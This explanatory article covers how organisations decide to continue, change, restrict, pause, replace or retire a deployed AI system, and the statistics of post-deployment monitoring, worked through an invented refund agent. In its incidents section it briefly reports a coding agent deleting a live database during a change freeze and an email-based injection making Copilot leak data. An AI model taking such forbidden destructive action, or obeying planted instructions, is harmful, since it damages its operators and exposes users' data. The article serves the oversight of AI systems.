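# Continue, change, reduce autonomy, pause, replace or retire: decisions after a production review of an AI system

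## What can a production review decide?

A production review examines an AI system in live use and ends in a recorded decision about the system's future. "Production" is the software industry's word for live use, where, unlike in testing, the system's outputs affect real work or real people. The people who approve a system for launch have mostly test results to go on. Live use then brings customers, data and pressures that the tests left out, so at some point somebody has to look at what the system has been doing and decide whether it should continue.

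A production review examines the whole AI system, of which the model is one part. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a customer's message into a proposed reply. The system also includes everything the organisation has built around the model: the written instructions sent with each message (the prompt), the databases and software tools the model can use, the output filters, the spending limits, and the staff who take over difficult cases. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an AI system in similarly broad terms and adds that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. Autonomy here means how much a system may do without a person acting or approving.

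The distinction matters because a review can often leave the model unchanged and change something around it, and because many organisations did not train the model they depend on. NIST's *Manage*, the chapter on responding to risk in the framework's playbook, warns that models trained elsewhere make bad outcomes harder to anticipate, and that limited documentation makes it harder for staff to find the cause of a failure.

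Some production reviews are scheduled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, which develops the Claude models, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Other reviews follow an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of one. A review can also start when measured harm exceeds the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the rate or amount of harm it said beforehand that it would accept. This works only if someone is measuring the harm. NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment.

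Finally, the circumstances may change while the system stays the same. The supplier may issue a new model version, a law may come into force, or the organisation may want to give the system more to do. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires the company to update its published risk assessment if a major incident or an expansion of the system's role materially alters the earlier findings. Smaller organisations could copy OpenAI's practice of writing down, when it accepts a model's risks, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop holding, so that staff know in advance what would lead them to reconsider the decision.

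### The six decisions

A review can end in six ways. To *continue* is to leave the system and its authority as they are. To *change* it is to alter the system itself (its model, prompt, threshold, data, tools or filters) while its job stays the same. To *reduce autonomy*, or demote, is to keep the system working but narrow what it may do on its own. Restoring that authority is called promotion. To *pause* is to stop the system, or one of its functions, and decide later whether to restart it. To *replace* is to give its job to another model, another system or a process without AI. To *retire* is to end its use permanently and deal with its access rights, records and remaining effects.

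| Decision | What changes | Who does the work meanwhile | Can the organisation undo it? | Does the system still produce evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | The system | Yes, at any later review | Yes, on the whole job |
| Change | The system itself | Usually the old version, until the new one is ready | Usually, if the old version still runs | Yes, but old results prove less about the new version |
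| Reduce autonomy | What the system may do without a person | The system, with people approving part of its work | Yes, by promotion | Yes, on every case it still handles |
| Pause | The system or one function stops for now | The fallback | Yes, once the system meets the restart criteria | No new results from live use |
| Replace | Who or what holds the job | The old system or a fallback until handover, then the successor | Only while the old system remains available | The old one stops at handover; the successor starts with little |
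| Retire | Use ends for good | Nobody, or whatever has taken over the job | Hardly; a return amounts to a new launch | No, only its records remain |

A fallback is whatever does the work when the system does not, such as people, simpler software or an earlier version. Restart criteria are the conditions someone must show have been met before a paused system runs again. Without them, a pause can continue indefinitely and become a retirement that nobody decided on or cleaned up after.

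Pausing and retiring a system can look identical at first, because both involve switching it off. They differ in what the organisation intends and in what it does next about passwords, data and the people already affected. Reducing autonomy is harder to distinguish from pausing a single function. The organisation has reduced autonomy if the system still prepares a recommendation in each case and a person approves it. If the system no longer receives those cases, the organisation has paused that function and will learn nothing more about how well the system would have handled them.

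A review can lead to more than one decision, and often should. An organisation may reduce a system's autonomy while engineers build a change, then restore it if the change works. It may also pause a system and decide a few days later to replace it. Replacing a system normally means retiring it too, because giving its job to a successor doesn't remove the old system's access to, for example, a payment account. The review record therefore needs to list each decision separately and name an owner for each. Product law also gives its own meanings to words such as "recall" and "withdrawal".

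### The refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent, an AI system that reads customers' refund requests, checks them against orders and pays without anyone's approval. It handles 20,000 requests a month. For the review, staff draw an audit sample, a set of randomly chosen finished cases that people check in full to estimate the error rate. They find 12 wrong payments in 600 cases, or 2%. The retailer's tolerance is 1.5%, or 300 wrong payments a month. If the sample is typical of the month, the agent makes about 400.

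The staff also look for serious errors, which are rare but do far more harm than ordinary mistakes. In this example, a serious error costs $20,000. The sample contains none, but this is only weak evidence that the system doesn't make them, because a sample can miss rare errors.

The retailer can make any of the six decisions. It can continue if it has a good argument for accepting the excess. It can change the agent, perhaps by rewriting the instructions on late returns. It can reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring human approval for the 4,000 refunds a month above $100, while the other 16,000 requests go through as before. It can pause the agent, which would send all 20,000 requests to staff or other software. It can replace the agent with another supplier's agent or a fixed set of rules. Or it can retire the agent, which means revoking its power to pay, keeping its records and resolving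 the cases of customers it has already paid wrongly.

### How NIST divides the ground

Published frameworks differ in which of these decisions they cover. NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and its playbook suggests actions under each. Manage 2.4 is the item closest to a production review's harder choices. It calls for working mechanisms, and for people with clear responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. NIST uses "supersede" to mean bypassing the system and pairs "deactivate" with decommissioning, but it does not explain "disengage".

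NIST names five conditions under which removal may be necessary:

- the system has reached the end of its lifetime;
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance;
- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the mitigations that are feasible fall short of regulation, law, norms or standards;
- monitoring reveals an approaching risk, and nobody can find or install a feasible mitigation in time.

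Three of these five conditions describe a repair that has failed or cannot arrive soon enough. The tolerance condition applies whether or not anyone has tried to fix the problem, and the refund agent already appears to meet it. In the same chapter, NIST repeatedly suggests that organisations decommission systems that exceed their risk tolerances. Taken literally, that advice would mean decommissioning the refund agent for exceeding its tolerance by half a percentage point.

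The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Manage 2.4, where NIST allows for temporary or permanent removal of a model, a component or the entire system. NIST also advises organisations to keep backup systems ready, investigate root causes, preserve material for forensic and legal review, and set criteria for redeploying updated components. Redeployment criteria would have little use if every breach of tolerance ended in permanent removal. The more sensible interpretation is that a breach makes removal an option, alongside any available repairs.

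In the terms used here, Manage 2.4 covers pausing and retiring, and touches on replacing. The playbook addresses whether deployment should proceed under Manage 1.1, and alternatives without AI under Manage 2.1. Reducing autonomy has no entry of its own. The closest guidance is in Manage 2.2, which is about sustaining the value of deployed systems. There NIST suggests business rules that restrict outputs in certain contexts, and gives the example of limiting the speed of autonomous vehicles. A team that turns to Manage 2.4 after an incident will find little about keeping a system running with less autonomy.

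Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, recommends working out before an incident what staff can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

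NIST is revising the framework, and the playbook will follow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Manage 2.4 mentions none of these, so its substance may well survive, though this is not yet certain. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency also plans to update its core incident-response guide for AI and may add a part on malfunctions and unintended actions. The guide would then cover more of the events that prompt most production reviews.

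### Deployment corrections, and what developers have written since

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a more detailed list. It covers what developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, could do on discovering that a model already in customers' hands was dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams found very little public work on this question and proposed twenty measures in five groups.

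User-based restrictions block particular users or limit access to an approved list. Access frequency limits, or throttling, cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications. Capability and feature restrictions include shortening the text a model can process at once, filtering its outputs, and limiting its autonomy so that it cannot set itself new sub-goals or execute tasks when it could just answer questions. Use-case restrictions bar high-stakes applications, narrow a model to one purpose, or remove tools such as web browsing. Shutdown can mean removing the model from the market, cutting its power, decommissioning it, or suspending it until independent reviewers approve redeployment.

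These groups are sorted by what the developer does to the system, and the six decisions by what happens to the job, so the two lists don't match one to one. An output filter is a change. Autonomy limits and tool limits reduce autonomy, and so does a throttle if people handle the overflow. Market removal could be a pause or a retirement. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company withdraws its model from everyone after attackers learn to defeat its filters, trains its detection systems against the attack, tests the repair and then restores service. This is a pause in both intention and outcome, although the measure's name sounds final. The sources disagree about decommissioning, which for O'Brien and colleagues includes destroying data and other assets associated with the model, whereas NIST wants material preserved for investigators and courts.

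The paper proposes so many intermediate steps because shutting down a model harms those who depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, before either had gathered many dependents. The paper warns that companies may hesitate more once a model is built into other people's products. These measures work only where the developer controls access to the model, for instance through an online interface. Once anyone can download the model and run it privately, most of them no longer work.

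Developers have since published their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and finds shared components such as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. The policies concern catastrophic harm, so they would not cover a problem like a 2% rate of wrong refunds. They are still the best public record of what developers say they will do about a model already in use.

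Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, set out the clearest sequence of responses. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first take interim measures, such as blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model in one domain or making its monitoring more sensitive. If those could not contain the risk, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards met the standard. This second step combines a pause with a replacement and sets a condition for restarting.

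The version in force since July 2026 no longer contains that ladder. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations that depend on its competitors. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider pausing". It argues that a developer who stops alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is about rival laboratories and gives little help to the retailer, whose tolerance concerns its own payments.

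Other developers commit more to a process than to particular steps. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for updating risk assessments and safeguards based on monitoring and incidents after release. Its safeguards against models that act contrary to human intentions include "limiting affordances", or restricting the actions available to a model, which is close to reducing its autonomy. OpenAI describes teams that investigate and contain incidents and fix their causes, but does not specify in its account of incident response which restrictions those teams may impose.

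For an organisation that builds on somebody else's model, these changes come from the supplier. If the supplier blocks certain responses or substitutes a weaker model, the refund agent changes without any decision by the retailer, and the 600 audited cases come from a system no longer in use. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write such corrections into their contracts and work out fallbacks with customers in advance, primarily for safety-critical uses. A refund desk is not safety-critical, so the retailer would probably have to arrange its own fallback.

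## What evidence does a review have, and how much can it prove?

The retailer's audit found that the agent got 2% of payments wrong, above the 1.5% tolerance, but a sample of 600 is too small to show that the agent's overall error rate exceeds that tolerance. A review can also draw on confirmed outcomes, incidents and near misses, human overrides, complaints, repeat tests and measures of drift, though each of these can mislead too.

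### What NIST learned about monitoring

The calls for more monitoring guidance that NIST recorded come from a report it numbers AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. Its three workshops, held in spring 2025, drew 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and a larger group of 157, and its literature review covered 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and excerpts from the papers went through the same sorting. The outcome is six categories of monitoring, which are easier to grasp with the refund agent in mind:

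- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended? (Does the agent pay the right people the right amounts?)
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? (Does the order database answer in time?)
- **Human factors:** are its outputs clear to people and of good quality? (Can a customer understand a refusal?)
- **Security:** is it open to attack or misuse? (Can a fraudster talk it into paying?)
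- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and policies? (Does it respect consumer law?)
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it have wide effects downstream, good or bad? (Do other shops' customers start to expect instant refunds?)

The audit of 600 payments covers almost only functionality. An agent with a very low error rate could still be vulnerable to a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

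Several of the gaps described in AI 800-4 directly affect a review's decision. Workshop attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a correction or a review. They lacked reliable reference answers for judging live outputs, did not know how to tell when a model had gone stale, and were unsure what should happen after someone spots an anomaly. An organisation can set thresholds by itself, as the retailer did when it wrote down a threshold of 1.5%. Missing reference answers are harder to fix, because without them nobody can say whether an output was wrong. Rao and colleagues recorded expert opinion and did not test any monitoring method, so the report is a better guide to what people find difficult than to what works.

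### Confirmed outcomes and audit samples

A confirmed outcome is what turned out to be true in a case the system has already decided. It is the best evidence available, but it usually comes late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a company may learn of a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and of a loan default only months after it lent the money. If a customer seeking a refund falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, the retailer may not find out until the courier finishes its inquiry. By then the retailer may have rewritten the agent's instructions, so the outcome is evidence about a version it no longer runs. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether an applicant rejected by a lender would have repaid.

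Audit samples avoid the wait, because staff choose when to check and work out the right answer themselves. Random selection lets them generalise from 600 cases to 20,000. The main weakness is that the checks themselves can miss errors. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), an independent researcher's account of failures in large live systems, describes a pipeline that matched a client to a near-duplicate record in its first step. The later steps fetched the wrong profile, applied the risk rules to it and produced a coherent but entirely wrong result, and each step passed its own checks. The team needed several days to find the fault. An auditor who reads only the refund agent's own summary of an order would miss an error like this, so a full check has to start from the original order and delivery records. Pandey's cases are one practitioner's observations, so they are good evidence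 that such failures happen but can't show how often.

### Incidents and near misses

A single confirmed incident proves that a system can fail in a particular way, which may be enough to justify action. Counting incidents is much less informative.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and separates harm that happened from harm shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, though nobody documented harm to a customer. Like the Copilot case, a near miss reveals a weakness but doesn't show how often that weakness will cause harm.

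Kumar and colleagues catalogued 336 events in which a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm. The share was 8% for systems that needed human approval and 54% for fully autonomous ones. They reject these two figures as proof that human approval prevents harm. Their catalogue does not count how many agents of each kind were in use, and the events came to light by different routes. Across the whole catalogue, only two of the 199 responsible disclosures of weaknesses involved harm, compared with 92 of the 110 records of attacks or attempts in the wild. The share of events involving harm therefore depends largely on the mix of sources.

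Official reporting has the same defect. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse-event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Those devices may be worse than others or more widely used, or their makers may report more diligently. Without usage figures, the database can't show which explanation is right. None of the reports included the location of the event. Two reports were classified as deaths, and in both cases the person reporting had not attributed the death to the device.

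Public databases are biased towards incidents that journalists notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges that they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that collecting incidents this way favours sudden, visible events over harms that build up slowly, such as dependency. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. The retailer is better placed than these researchers because it knows the total number of requests the agent handled, 20,000, but it still doesn't know how many errors went unreported.

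### Overrides, complaints and repeat tests

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system proposed. The refund agent pays without approval, so for now the closest equivalent is a payment that staff later reverse. A sudden rise in overrides is a useful warning. Pandey describes a decision service that fell back on partial data whenever it was overloaded. Response times and error logs looked normal throughout, and the team found the problem by comparing slow periods with measures of decision quality, including the override rate.

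An override rate is much harder to interpret than a change in that rate, because it depends on the reviewers as well as the system. A 2% rate could come from a system that is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or from a system that is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in five. Habit can also lead reviewers to override too rarely or too often. Someone who has approved thousands of correct refunds may stop reading them, while a colleague may trim every generous refund because the department has always done so. To tell these situations apart, staff have to audit some of the approved cases and some of the overridden ones.

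Complaints are a biased sample of a system's errors because they come from people with a reason to complain. One attendee at the NIST workshops observed that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. Complaints about the refund agent will come from customers whose valid claims it refused, but probably not from customers it paid twice, so complaints could fall while wrong payments rise.

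In a repeat test, staff run known cases through the system again. Because the inputs are the same, a change in the answers suggests either that the system has changed, for example because the supplier updated the model without announcing it, or that the model's answers vary randomly. Staff can also check for inconsistency by sending the same request in different ways. Pandey reports that one access-control service gave different decisions on the same request depending on whether it arrived through the web interface or directly from other software. Each channel looked acceptable until the team sent matching requests through both. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and a fixed set of test cases gradually becomes less like what customers send. Repeat tests are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for showing that either version works well.

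### Why drift is not harm

Drift is change over time in the data a system meets. Monitoring teams often track input drift, a change in the requests that arrive, because they can measure it without waiting for outcomes. Leest and colleagues note that practitioners rely on such measures even though these measures correlate weakly with loss of performance.

Either one can occur without the other. After Christmas, the refund agent might receive three times as many gift returns as usual. Every measure of input drift would jump, but if the agent handles gifts well, its error rate would stay the same. If the retailer instead shortens its return window from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, the agent will keep refunding goods returned on day 45. No input measure will move, because the same requests keep arriving. Statisticians call this second change concept drift, because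 the relationship between the input and the right answer has changed.

The size of a shift does not reveal its cause. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them really will leave and the model may need retraining. But a faulty step in the data pipeline may instead have filled in zeros for active listeners, in which case their behaviour is unchanged and an engineer needs to repair the pipeline. A short delay in one important field might seriously damage predictions, even if a large gap elsewhere in the data would barely affect them.

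Drift measures can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with data drawn from an unchanging source. The population stability index is a common measure that sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share with its earlier share. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 cases, and an average of 1.6 false alarms when each batch held 200. The index was mostly measuring random variation in small samples.

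Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose one statistical test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than an amount τ that the organisation set beforehand. Only the second test bears on a risk tolerance, and it requires confirmed outcomes, which the first does not.

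### What 600 audited cases can prove

If the retailer audited another 600 payments from the same month, it would probably not find exactly 12 wrong. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true error rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice when errors are uncommon:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of cases checked, and z sets the level of confidence, with 1.96 giving 95%. At that level, if staff repeated the audit many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The square root reflects how much the error rate varies by chance in samples of this size. When p is small, the terms in z² shift the range up slightly. A simpler formula without them would give a range of zero to zero for any sample with no errors.

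For the refund agent, p is 0.02 and n is 600, so the numerator is 0.0232 ± 0.0117 and the denominator is 1.0064. This gives an interval of about 1.1% to 3.5%, or roughly 230 to 690 wrong payments a month over 20,000 requests. The tolerance of 1.5%, or 300 a month, lies inside that range, so the audit doesn't show whether the agent meets it. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1.5% would produce 12 or more errors in about one in five samples of 600.

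A larger audit could settle the question. If staff checked 3,000 payments and found 60 wrong, the rate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.6% to 2.6% and exclude the tolerance.

The formula also assumes that staff drew the cases independently. If they audited a few whole days to save time, one bad day could account for most of the errors, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives. The Wilson interval around Kumar and colleagues' 24% is 20% to 29%, but when they allowed for many records coming from the same source, it widened to 15% to 38%.

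Serious errors need a different calculation, because the sample contains none. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small rates the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the refund agent it gives 3/600, or 0.5%, so a clean audit is still compatible with as many as 100 serious errors a month. At $20,000 each, those errors would cost $2 million.

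That figure is an upper limit, and the agent may well make no serious errors. But if it made 20 a month, costing $400,000 in total, a random audit of 600 cases would include none of them about 55% of the time. The number of clean cases needed depends on the decision they have to support.

### Failures that an average hides

The retailer's 2% is an average over every kind of request, and some customers may fare much worse. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using a dataset of 223,228 images. The model was right on 87% of the test images but found only 47% of the enlarged hearts, a measure called sensitivity.

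When the researchers divided patients by recorded traits such as sex, age and race, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. They then used an algorithm to group images by similarity, as measured by AI models, regardless of the recorded traits. Across the resulting 15 groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. In a group made up largely of men with a high body-mass index, the model was right 89% of the time, slightly better than its average, but missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts. Its accuracy was high because most people in the group were healthy and it classified nearly everyone as healthy. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model flagged almost everybody.

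Some of the groups remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. Reviewers can use a method like this to find where to look, but a specialist may still have to work out what the cases have in common.

A random audit may also include too few cases from a small group to estimate its error rate well. If 1,000 of the refund agent's monthly requests concern gifts, a random audit of 600 would include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 were correct, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to about 10%. Staff can reduce this uncertainty by sampling more heavily from groups where failure would matter, then weighting the results when they estimate the overall rate. They should choose those groups before they see the errors, because if they search enough groups afterwards, they will find one that looks bad by chance.

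### Why daily checks raise false alarms

When nothing is wrong, a single test at the usual 5% level still signals a problem one time in 20. If a team checks a dashboard every day and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after k days is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is already 79% after 30 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, observes that someone who tests a stable model this way for a year will almost certainly see false alarms. Real dashboards often reuse some of the previous day's data, which makes the checks less independent, so the chance of at least one false alarm still rises, but more slowly.

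Control charts, which come from factory quality control, were designed for repeated checking. A popular version is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, recommends it for subtle, gradual change. The chart keeps a running total of how far results exceed what staff expect, less a small allowance for chance:

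new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this period's result − expected result − allowance)

Suppose the retailer audits 150 payments a week. At its tolerated error rate, it would expect 2.25 wrong payments a week, and it sets the allowance at 0.75. Each week it therefore adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 3, the sum of those two figures. Four weeks with 4, 5, 4 and 5 errors would take the total to 1, 3, 4 and 6. No single week would fail a 5% test, but with an alarm limit of 5 the chart would signal in the fourth week.

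The limit determines how often a chart raises false alarms. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes a standard measure of this, the average run length, which is the average number of checks before a chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for models that predict disease, tried several limits in 48 simulated runs. With the lowest limit, the chart caught 41 of the 48 shifts and raised 59 false alarms, about one every 10 checks. With a limit twice as high, it caught 38 shifts and raised 11 false alarms, about one every 52 checks, but the typical delay in detection rose from zero to two checks. A team can run a separate chart for a vulnerable group, as *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*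 (2025) proposes, but each extra chart adds false alarms.

A control chart will eventually give a false alarm. Sequential tests limit the chance that this ever happens. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A monitor that signals only when the gambler reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often people check the results.

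Farran built such a test for models that output probabilities and ran 10,000 trials on synthetic data. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of them and found the change in the rest, after an average of 77 cases when the change was sudden and 1,919 when it began in one part of the data and spread. Four widely used detectors with default settings raised false alarms in more than 89% of trials. A fifth, ADWIN, had fewer false alarms (0.9%) and faster detection than Farran's test, but it isn't guaranteed to do as well over a longer period.

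Farran's test requires confirmed outcomes and detects change in either direction, so an improvement in the agent could trigger it. It would not flag an agent with a constant 2% error rate since launch. To check whether errors are within a set tolerance, the retailer would need to test the error rate itself.

### Detecting harm with few confirmed outcomes

Some methods try to estimate current performance without new outcomes by adjusting old cases with known answers to resemble the present, then testing the model on them. Leest and colleagues compared such methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right people without flagging too many others. Importance weighting, an established method, gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. When users' behaviour had really changed, its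 estimate of F1 was off by 0.01 on average. When a data fault had caused the shift, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. Optimal transport, a second method, was off by only 0.05 for the data fault but by 0.41 for the change in behaviour. The researchers' own method reproduces both kinds of change together and generally gave better estimates, but it needs a data pipeline that records its own faults.

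*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists other recent attempts to distinguish harmful from harmless change without outcome data, and argues that none of them connects an alarm to a response procedure.

A small number of confirmed outcomes can greatly improve an estimate of the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines them with a second model's guesses about the remaining cases. Suppose the second model judges 1,500 refunds and marks 5% as wrong. Staff check another 100 in full and find three errors, but the second model marks six of the same 100 as wrong. It overcounts by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2%. The method then calculates a margin of uncertainty for this estimate and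 raises an alarm only if, even after allowing for that margin, the error rate has risen above its starting level by more than the tolerance.

The monitor received one confirmed case and 15 unconfirmed ones at each step. In an image-recognition task, errors passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a method using only confirmed cases raised it at about step 800. A method using no confirmed cases never raised it during the experiment. With a language model answering questions, errors passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the method using only confirmed cases raised it at about step 530. A more capable second model shortened the delay further.

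These savings are real but modest. In the language task, the monitor needed about 220 confirmed cases after the limit was passed, and the researchers' main settings allowed a false-alarm risk of up to 25%. The method also tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the retailer used this method, it would be wise to restart the average whenever it changed the agent.

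## When may a system continue unchanged?

The audit of 600 payments didn't show whether the refund agent meets its 1.5% tolerance. Using a 95% Wilson interval, 15 or more wrong payments would have shown a breach, and three or fewer would have shown compliance. Staff found 12, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. On one view, a system may keep running until somebody shows a fault, while on the other, its approval expires unless the organisation can justify renewing it.

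### The case for waiting until a fault appears

A system in live use has already passed one approval, and people have arranged their work around it. If reviewers demand fresh proof at each review, they may remove a good system only because their sample was small. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, well within tolerance, would produce more than three errors in about 85% of audits of 600.

Proof also takes time. If fully checking one payment takes ten minutes, checking 600 takes 100 hours. An organisation that repeated such an audit every year for 50 minor tools would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, which is nearly three people's full-time work. Those people would then have less time for the few systems that could do serious harm.

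US bank regulators accepted much of this reasoning in April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties how often a bank checks a model to the model's purpose, how often it changes and other practical matters. If a bank judges a model immaterial because little depends on its output, the bank may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more. The consultancy KPMG notes that the regulators no longer expect a review at least once a year. The trade magazine Bank Director expects banks to avoid unnecessary costs by reviewing simple, stable models less often.

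However, the guidance offers limited support for leaving AI systems unchanged. It isn't binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. Under the guidance, a bank still keeps even immaterial models on its list and monitors them.

### The case for approval that expires

Small samples can also hide a breach. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would produce fewer than 15 errors in more than three out of four audits of 600, so an organisation that waited for proof of a breach would usually keep the agent. If nobody audits the agent, the organisation may never get that proof.

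Approval also depends on evidence about a particular version of a system doing a particular job, and both the version and the job can change. Engineers often set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating the model version, setting and level of capability beyond which the argument no longer holds. A good safety case "degrades silently" without some way of keeping it valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, new data and new tools among the changes that can invalidate old evidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that an authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident or an unapproved change.

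Reviewers need not replace all their evidence whenever some of it expires. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for linking evidence to decisions about AI systems. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, if the retailer rewrote the agent's instructions on late returns, it would need a new estimate of the error rate, but could still rely on a test showing that the payment server rejects refunds above a fixed limit. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

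Either rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm and how easily staff can get better evidence. The operator can get that evidence far more easily than a customer can, because it holds the logs and can order an audit. A customer who is wrongly refused can't tell how many others were. For these reasons, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the system to continue, and the amount of proof should depend on the harm the system could do. Renewing a tool that suggests labels for office photographs might take five minutes, enough for someone to confirm that the tool and its job haven't changed. An agent that spends money without approval needs much more proof.

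### What a positive case contains

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) bases confidence in a deployed system on whether it still operates within its scope, still works and still carries acceptable risks. To check this, a reviewer needs recent evidence of both benefits and errors. The evidence of benefit should measure what the organisation bought the system to achieve, such as shorter waits for customers, because a count of requests handled shows only how much the system is used. Errors should be within tolerance even after the reviewer allows for sampling uncertainty, and serious errors need a separate limit.

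Staff also need to have tested the safeguards. Srivastava gives a safeguard credit only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. To test a spending limit, staff could submit a refund above it and check whether the payment server rejects the request, whatever the model has written. Srivastava also warns of approval steps that reviewers treat as a formality and monitors that nobody owns. Neither problem would lower a model's benchmark score. Each system therefore needs a named owner with the authority and time to act on a warning.

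The system's present use must still match the purpose the organisation approved. The Federal Reserve points out that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. For example, staff might start sending injury compensation claims to a refund agent because it works quickly.

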